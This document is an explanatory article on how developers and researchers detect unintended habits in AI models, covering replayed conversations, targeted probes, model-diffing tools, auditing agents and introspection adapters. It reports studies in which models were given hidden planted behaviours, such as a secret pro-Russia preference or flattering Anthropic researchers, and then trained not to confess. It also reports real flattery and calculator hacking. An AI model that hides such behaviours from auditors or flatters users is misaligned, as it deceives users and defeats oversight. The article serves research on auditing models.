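Agents pose a further problem because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. GPT‑5.4 tried to tell simulated work from real work. It mistook simulated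 work for real work 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked this extra material and 49.5% when it had it, where 50% would mean guessing.

OpenAI has used this version on its employees' work in Codex, most recently in September 2026. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT‑6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT‑5.6 Sol. Employees also noticed GPT‑5.5's frequent mentions of goblins in Codex, so the same simulated tasks would be a good place to count such words.

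### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't use ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of them and had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in each. They compared the rates of misconduct with those in ChatGPT's real traffic.

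The estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, though not to forecast a rate precisely. GPT‑5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were years older than the model. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

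Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with agents and tools as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that the same post reports across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six. The two averages probably use different methods, and a few enormous errors could dominate one of them. Still, it makes sense that WildChat would do badly on these categories, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of only a greeting.

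Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0, and judgments about concealed uncertainty got worse by the most. Hiding the reasoning would make no difference for a tic in the visible answer.

Because WildChat is public, anyone can give the same opening prompts to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did so with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four laboratories. They asked GPT‑5.4 whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for. An outsider could instead ask the grader about odd phrasing and show it many answers at once.

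### What a replay leaves out

The ChatGPT study covered only Thinking models and only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improvements. It excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API, Codex, employees and any conversation with an attached file. A habit that appeared mainly when people uploaded documents would therefore not have shown up.

Each simulation also produces only one new answer per conversation. The earlier answers are still in the old model's style, which the new model may partly imitate, and a habit that builds up over ten turns won't appear. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were measuring misconduct, and style may depend more than misconduct does on what the model has already written.

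Rare behaviours can also go undetected. The audit's threshold of about 0.003% for detecting a new behaviour applies to the large sample of real conversations from after GPT‑5.4's release. Under the same assumptions, a simulation of 200,000 answers would have a threshold of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Measuring a known behaviour is easier, and OpenAI puts that limit at one in 200,000 messages.

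At such low rates, even a small grading error matters. GPT‑5.4 produced 4.6 extremist answers per 100,000. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in every 10,000, it would add about ten false cases per 100,000 and more than triple the apparent rate. Using the same grader before and after release helps because similar false alarms appear in both measurements. The graders for misalignment also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to follow in future models.

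### Looking for style in the replayed answers

OpenAI says deployment simulation could be used to study any property of a model in use, which would include its style. The categories OpenAI has published all concern misconduct. The closest to flattery is probably encouraging emotional reliance. For that category, the simulation predicted a slight fall, but the real rate rose two and a half times. Although this is one category in one release, it is a reason to test the method on tone before trusting it.

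A verbal tic should be easier to measure, because a program can count a word without a grader. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the old model mentions goblins once in 10,000 answers and the new one 2.75 times. In 200,000 replayed answers from each model, the expected counts would be 20 and 55, a clear difference. If 2.5% of the openings came from users of the Nerdy personality, and the replay kept that personality's system prompt, 5,000 of each model's answers would be in the Nerdy personality.

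OpenAI probably had the material for such a count before it released GPT‑5.5. The system cards for GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5 include estimates of harmful content based on a sample that OpenAI says resembles real traffic. Searching the same answers for "goblin" would have taken very little work and could have supplied the prevalence figure missing from OpenAI's history of the habit.

The automated audit might not have helped a developer who had no suspect word to search for, because it looks for misalignment, and goblin metaphors aren't deceptive. The developer could instead compare all the vocabulary in the two models' answers, since both models would have replied to the same openings.

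## Targeted probes, paired comparisons and auditing agents

Replayed conversations show how a model behaves in ordinary use, but a rare habit may appear in only a handful of 100,000 answers. Investigators who suspect a particular habit can find it much faster by writing prompts that should bring it out. Those with no clear suspicion can have another language model compare two models' answers, use an automated agent to question a model, or train the model to describe its own habits.

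### Probing for a suspected habit

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model compares things to lighthouses, especially under a playful system prompt. It writes 200 requests that leave room for a comparison but don't ask for one, such as "Explain how a mortgage works". It gives each request to the old and new models, once with a plain system prompt and once with a playful one, and keeps everything else the same. A program searches the 800 answers for "lighthouse", and a person discards the mentions of real lighthouses.

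| | Plain prompt | Playful prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1.5 points |
| New model | 6 of 200 (3%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 15 points |

A playful prompt would probably make any model use more comparisons, so the 15-point rise is weak evidence of a change in training. But the same prompt raised the old model's rate by only 1.5 points. The gap between the two rises is 13.5 points. If the answers are independent, its standard error is:

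√[(0.005 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 200] ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The developer can then remove one sentence at a time from the playful prompt. If removing the sentence about playful language lowers the new model's rate from 18% to 5%, that sentence causes most of the effect.

Kutsyk and Zieliński used a similar subtraction in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). They trained a model to answer in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how French it was, and they subtracted the average score without the marker from the average with it. The difference was 0.26 after 100 training steps and 0.96 after 160.

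A word search can't detect a habit such as flattery, which needs a grader. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write scenarios that should elicit each behaviour studied. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as showing the behaviour. Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in 2025, also generates tests of a behaviour from a short description.

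Graders make mistakes, so the investigator should also run the probe on a model that doesn't have the habit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, ran this check for three invented quirks, including a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, their graders flagged 0.02% of the ordinary models' answers. The researchers attribute these flags to imperfect prompts and grading, so a measured rate near 0.02% would be very little evidence of a quirk.

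The investigator should also decide in advance what result will count. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes probes of 13 models with known planted behaviours, judged by two conditions registered beforehand. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over an ordinary model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. A probe can therefore give a negative result even when its designers know what they are looking for, because the behaviour is weak, the prompts don't suit it, or the ordinary model behaves similarly.

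Those conditions would be far too strict for a verbal tic. The new model in the lighthouse example, at 18% with the playful prompt, would fail both, but its users would certainly notice the lighthouses. The 18% also doesn't measure how common the habit is in normal use, because the developer chose requests that invite comparisons.

Probes take little effort to run, but each tests only the habit and conditions that somebody thought of. Lists of concepts that benchmarks neglect can suggest what else to probe. For example, Bohacek and colleagues found that staying professional during role-play was among the concepts benchmarks covered least, and a model's manner matters a good deal in role-play.

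### Having a model propose the differences

Probes about lighthouses will not reveal a model's habit of mentioning goblins. An investigator can look for habits that nobody suspects by giving two models the same prompts and having a third model describe how their answers differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this in rounds. The system is unrelated to OpenAI's staff "vibe checks".

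In the first round, GPT‑4o reads the two models' answers to 20 prompts, five prompts at a time. It proposes traits on which the models differ, such as a scale from formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judge a larger set of answer pairs. For each trait, a pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 for a tie. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if its verdict depends on the order, the system records a tie.

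VibeCheck discards a trait if its average score is within 0.05 of zero, because it hardly separates the models. It also discards a trait if the judges agree too little, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the judges agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.25, just above VibeCheck's minimum of 0.2. In later rounds, GPT‑4o looks for new traits in the pairs where the traits kept so far predict the wrong model. After three to five rounds, it usually finds few new ones.

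Dunlap and colleagues used VibeCheck to compare Meta's Llama‑3‑70B with GPT‑4 and Claude 3 Opus on real users' questions. Llama was friendlier, used more humour and bold type, and commented less on ethics. The traits VibeCheck found could be used to predict which model had written an answer about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a list of ten traits that GPT‑4o wrote without seeing the answers. VibeCheck's traits were no better than that list for predicting which answer people preferred.

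In another test, the researchers used only mathematics problems that both GPT‑4o and Llama‑405B had solved, so the models' scores were identical. VibeCheck's traits still identified which model had written a solution 97% of the time. Llama put its steps under headings and tended to over-explain them.

These are broad differences of manner, and VibeCheck would probably miss a verbal tic. If one model mentions lighthouses in 2% of its answers and the other never does, there is a 33% chance that 20 pairs contain at least one example (1 − 0.98^20). Even if GPT‑4o proposed lighthouses as a trait, its average score would be about 0.02, and VibeCheck would discard it. An investigator could lower the threshold, but would then have to judge many more answers to avoid false alarms.

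Judging is the expensive part of VibeCheck. Comparing 1,000 pairs of responses on ten traits, with two judges each seeing every pair in both orders, takes 40,000 judgements. The researchers therefore used cheap judges, which they say are often wrong. Running VibeCheck again can also produce different traits.

### Testing the proposals on fresh answers

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method better suited to uncommon habits. A language model notes the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat. Software groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "model A uses more tables". If one model mentioned a lighthouse in 2% of its answers, about 20 of the 1,000 pairs would contain one, perhaps enough to form a group.

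A judge then tests each claim on 500 new prompts. It decides whether the behaviour distinguishes the two answers and, if so, whether the claim names the right model. This gives two figures:

frequency = pairs where the claim applies ÷ all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it names the right model ÷ pairs where it applies

Suppose the claim about lighthouses applies to 10 of the 500 pairs and is right about nine. Its frequency is 2% and its accuracy 90%, so the habit is uncommon but clearly belongs to one model. VibeCheck's average would be (9 − 1) / 500 = 0.016, which looks like almost no difference.

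The researchers compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. They found that the stable version was more conversational, while the preview used more tables and mathematical notation. Google had not documented these changes. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Because these were real changes in a commercial model, they are better evidence that the method can find accidental quirks than tests on models with planted behaviours.

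The method can't find a habit that the prompts don't bring out. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The comparison missed this because the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to the WildChat prompts. It did find that the model's answers were shorter, less detailed and occasionally repetitive, but these real differences were side effects of the training.

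### Comparing internal features

Language models tend to describe differences in general terms. Software that checks every answer for thousands of features can produce more specific descriptions. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran other models' answers through Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split Llama's internal activity into about 61,500 labelled features, and recorded which ones appeared in each answer. They then subtracted one model's feature frequencies from another's to get a list of differences, which a language model turned into at most ten claims.

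The reader doesn't need access to the internal activity of the models that wrote the answers, so the method also works on closed commercial models. It used one-half to one-eighth as many tokens (pieces of text) as having a language model compare the answers directly. The reduction is largest with many models, because the reader processes each answer only once.

Some of the differences the researchers found look like accidental quirks. xAI's Grok‑4 asked for clarification more often than nine other leading models. LLaVA‑Next, a model that other developers had further trained to handle images, sometimes inserted a meaningless "everybody" or "nobody" into its answers. In a related search of the training data for the open model Tulu‑3, they found that mathematics prompts in a special format made the model add "I hope it is correct".

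Kempf and colleagues found that a version of this method and their own performed about equally well overall. The feature method described the increase in tables as an increase in vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw a table. Kempf and colleagues treat such literal descriptions as a weakness, but a literal description may be better for a verbal tic, since "mentions goblins" is more useful than "adopts a whimsical tone". Jiang and colleagues could apply the feature method only to texts of fewer than 2,048 tokens, so it could miss a habit that grows over a long conversation.

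An investigator with access to both models' internal activity can also compare it directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, gave the same texts to two models and trained a third network, called a crosscoder, to reconstruct the activity of both. They reserved some of its features for each model and shared the rest between them. A feature reserved for one model should capture something the other lacks.

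The crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3‑8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1‑8B. When the researchers artificially strengthened a feature, the model's answers usually changed to match the feature's description. In a simulation with known differences, the reserved features recovered more of the real differences than earlier designs, but also produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because missing a dangerous behaviour is worse. That trade is less attractive for harmless tics, because staff have to check each false alarm and missing a tic does little harm.

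Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing models with a crosscoder could have flagged GPT‑4o's flattery before its release, but they did not test this. The method seems less promising for detecting a habit of mentioning goblins. GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 presumably both had an internal representation of goblins and differed mainly in how readily they brought them up, so a crosscoder might well treat the feature as shared. Training a crosscoder is also a substantial project, since Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of internal activity patterns.

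### Agents that conduct the investigation

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, forms a hypothesis and writes new prompts to test it. To learn which tools help such an agent, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Several were stylistic, such as flattering the user, becoming steadily more peppy during a conversation or inserting self-promotion. Others were more worrying, such as a hidden preference for Russia's interests.

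The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two techniques. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and secrecy training.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. The table gives some of the results.

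| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing every prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The first tool, text completion, has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. The second has the model write what a user might say next, and the third has it continue an answer that the agent has begun. These tools helped only when another model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it used the tools badly, and in two-thirds of runs it never tried text completion.

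One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. In ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered this behaviour because it rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When the agent used a tool that had the model write the users' messages, some of the messages mentioned Anthropic, and the agent followed up. With this tool, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker secrecy training.

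Petri, another open-source tool from Anthropic, expands short instructions into long test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with 106 of its standard instructions and gave the agent the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts. This helped the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The standard instructions mostly concern dramatic situations such as sabotage, and the agent often pursued ideas from them instead of exploring for itself. A developer testing tone would have to write different instructions.

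The agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook this for flattery and missed the behaviour. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity had a similar problem. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Honesty steering, which alters internal activity to make a model more truthful, led some models to admit to faults they didn't have.

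The most encouraging result for stylistic quirks is that the agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat alone. It would probably have caught the flattery in the GPT‑4o update of April 2025, because the model flattered users often and openly. It would probably miss a word that appears once in 1,000 answers, since it might read only a few dozen.

The success rates also do not count false alarms. The agent could make nine wrong guesses and one right one and still succeed. Sixteen runs on a real model would produce 160 guesses, many of them repeated, and nobody would know which were right. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that an auditor found deliberately planted flaws in 96% of runs on models that predict patients' outcomes, but many of the other problems it reported were not confirmed when checked. Those models were very different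 from chatbots, though an agent that has to find something may raise false alarms with either. One remedy is to test each guess with a targeted probe, using new prompts and an ordinary model for comparison.

### Training a model to describe its habits

When asked whether it has odd habits, a model often gives a stock reply about being helpful. Researchers have therefore trained small add-ons, called adapters, that make a model more likely to report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers train one adapter across many models with known planted behaviours, so that each model describes its own behaviour. They then attach the adapter to a model they haven't examined.

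In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński proposed making a separate adapter for each model. Their method requires the model and the data from its latest round of fine-tuning:

1. Record the model's internal activity on up to 500 fine-tuning examples and on the same number of ordinary prompts. The average difference between the two should represent what the model learned.
2. Train the adapter on questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" while pushing the model's internal activity towards that difference.
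3. Penalise activity typical of performing a behaviour instead of describing it. Without this, a model that has learned to switch to French may answer the question in French.

The training takes at most 200 steps. The researchers tested both methods on seven versions of Qwen3‑14B with planted behaviours and one without. Some of the behaviours were stylistic. One model wrote its answer as a computer-terminal session whenever the user added a personal aside, and another rephrased word-counting answers as requests for cooperation.

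They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The new method averaged 66% and the older one 39%. The older method was especially erratic, scoring 100% on a model that inserted French phrases and 0% on one that switched entirely to French. In the second case, nearly every answer described a habit the model didn't have.

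False reports are the main weakness of both methods. A language model grading the answers classed 59% from the older method and 29% from the new one as invented behaviours. When six independent raters checked the grading, the older method's rate was only about 1.3 to 1.7 times the new one's, so the claim that the new method "roughly halves" false reports is somewhat overstated. Even reports that identified the right behaviour often included an invented trigger. For example, a model might correctly report that it uses French but wrongly give a Spanish greeting as the trigger.

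Some evidence suggests that a model's reports about its own habits reflect what it has learned and don't merely repeat its training data. One model gradually learned to switch to French. It reported the habit on at most 8% of questions while the habit was weak, and on more than half once it was strong. However, an auditor could have found this habit by searching the training data for French.

The method would be harder to apply to GPT‑5.5's goblin habit. In all seven planted cases, at least about 30% of the fine-tuning examples showed the behaviour. GPT‑5.5's data contained many goblins, but they presumably appeared in a far smaller share of a much more varied collection, so the average difference would mostly reflect other things. OpenAI also traced the habit to reinforcement learning, whereas Kutsyk and Zieliński tested only supervised fine-tuning and name reinforcement learning as a next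 step.

### Do planted quirks resemble accidental ones?

Researchers plant behaviours because they can't judge an auditor's answer without knowing the right one. But a method that finds planted behaviours may be much worse at finding habits that nobody intended.

Planted habits are usually stronger than accidental ones. The detection method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* worked on all seven models that passed the registered test, which is a good result for strong behaviours. But that test screened out the weak behaviours, which most resemble accidental tics.

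Planting a habit can also leave traces that have little to do with it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, which may make the model easier to audit than one whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. The change can also be obvious in the model's output. Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained to give risky financial advice. Its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model, so an auditor could tell at once that somebody had altered it.

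Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless quirks, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. Tools that read a model's internal activity often did worse on models trained this way. They did much worse still on models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers.

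That last result is bad news for auditors of commercial chatbots, because developers also train new models partly on old models' answers. But the experiment used models with only about a billion parameters, and its main results concern tools that inspect a model's internals. Methods that compare visible answers may be less sensitive to how a model acquired its habit.

Planting a behaviour can make some tools look worse as well. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a quirk often damages a model's general ability. Two models could show a quirk equally often while one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Across 19 models, a tool that translates internal activity into words revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They recommend checking an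 altered model's knowledge, conversation and naturalness as well as its quirk. They also blend the altered model with the original, which weakens the quirk somewhat but repairs much of the damage.

AuditBench is in one respect harder than auditing real models, because its models were trained to deny their behaviours, while a model with a goblin quirk will mention goblins to anyone who asks the right sort of question. Sheshadri and colleagues also reply to the objection by varying the training, and they advise others to test their tools on many kinds of model. Their results support that advice. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger secrecy training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

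The other half of the objection is that the auditor knows there is something to find, and varied training doesn't change that. The AuditBench agent was instructed to identify a planted behaviour, and every model had one. A developer checking a new release has no such assurance. In an invented example, 10 of 100 releases have a quirk worth fixing. An agent finds it in 58% of those and wrongly reports one in 30% of the other 90. That gives about six correct reports and 27 false ones, so fewer than one in five is right. The real false-alarm rate can't be measured with AuditBench because the benchmark includes no models without a planted behaviour. The AuditBench researchers also point out that Llama has quirks of its own, so some of the agent's "wrong" guesses may have been true.

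The evidence from accidental habits is more limited but more directly relevant. Paired comparisons found two habits that no one had planted, Gemini's tables and LLaVA‑Next's stray "nobody", but both were fairly common. The tables appeared in about one answer in seven, and the stray words were 8.6 percentage points more frequent than in the model LLaVA‑Next came from. A fairer test for verbal tics would compare GPT‑5.2 with GPT‑5.4 on ordinary requests, with a playful system prompt, and check whether a method finds the goblins without prior information about them.
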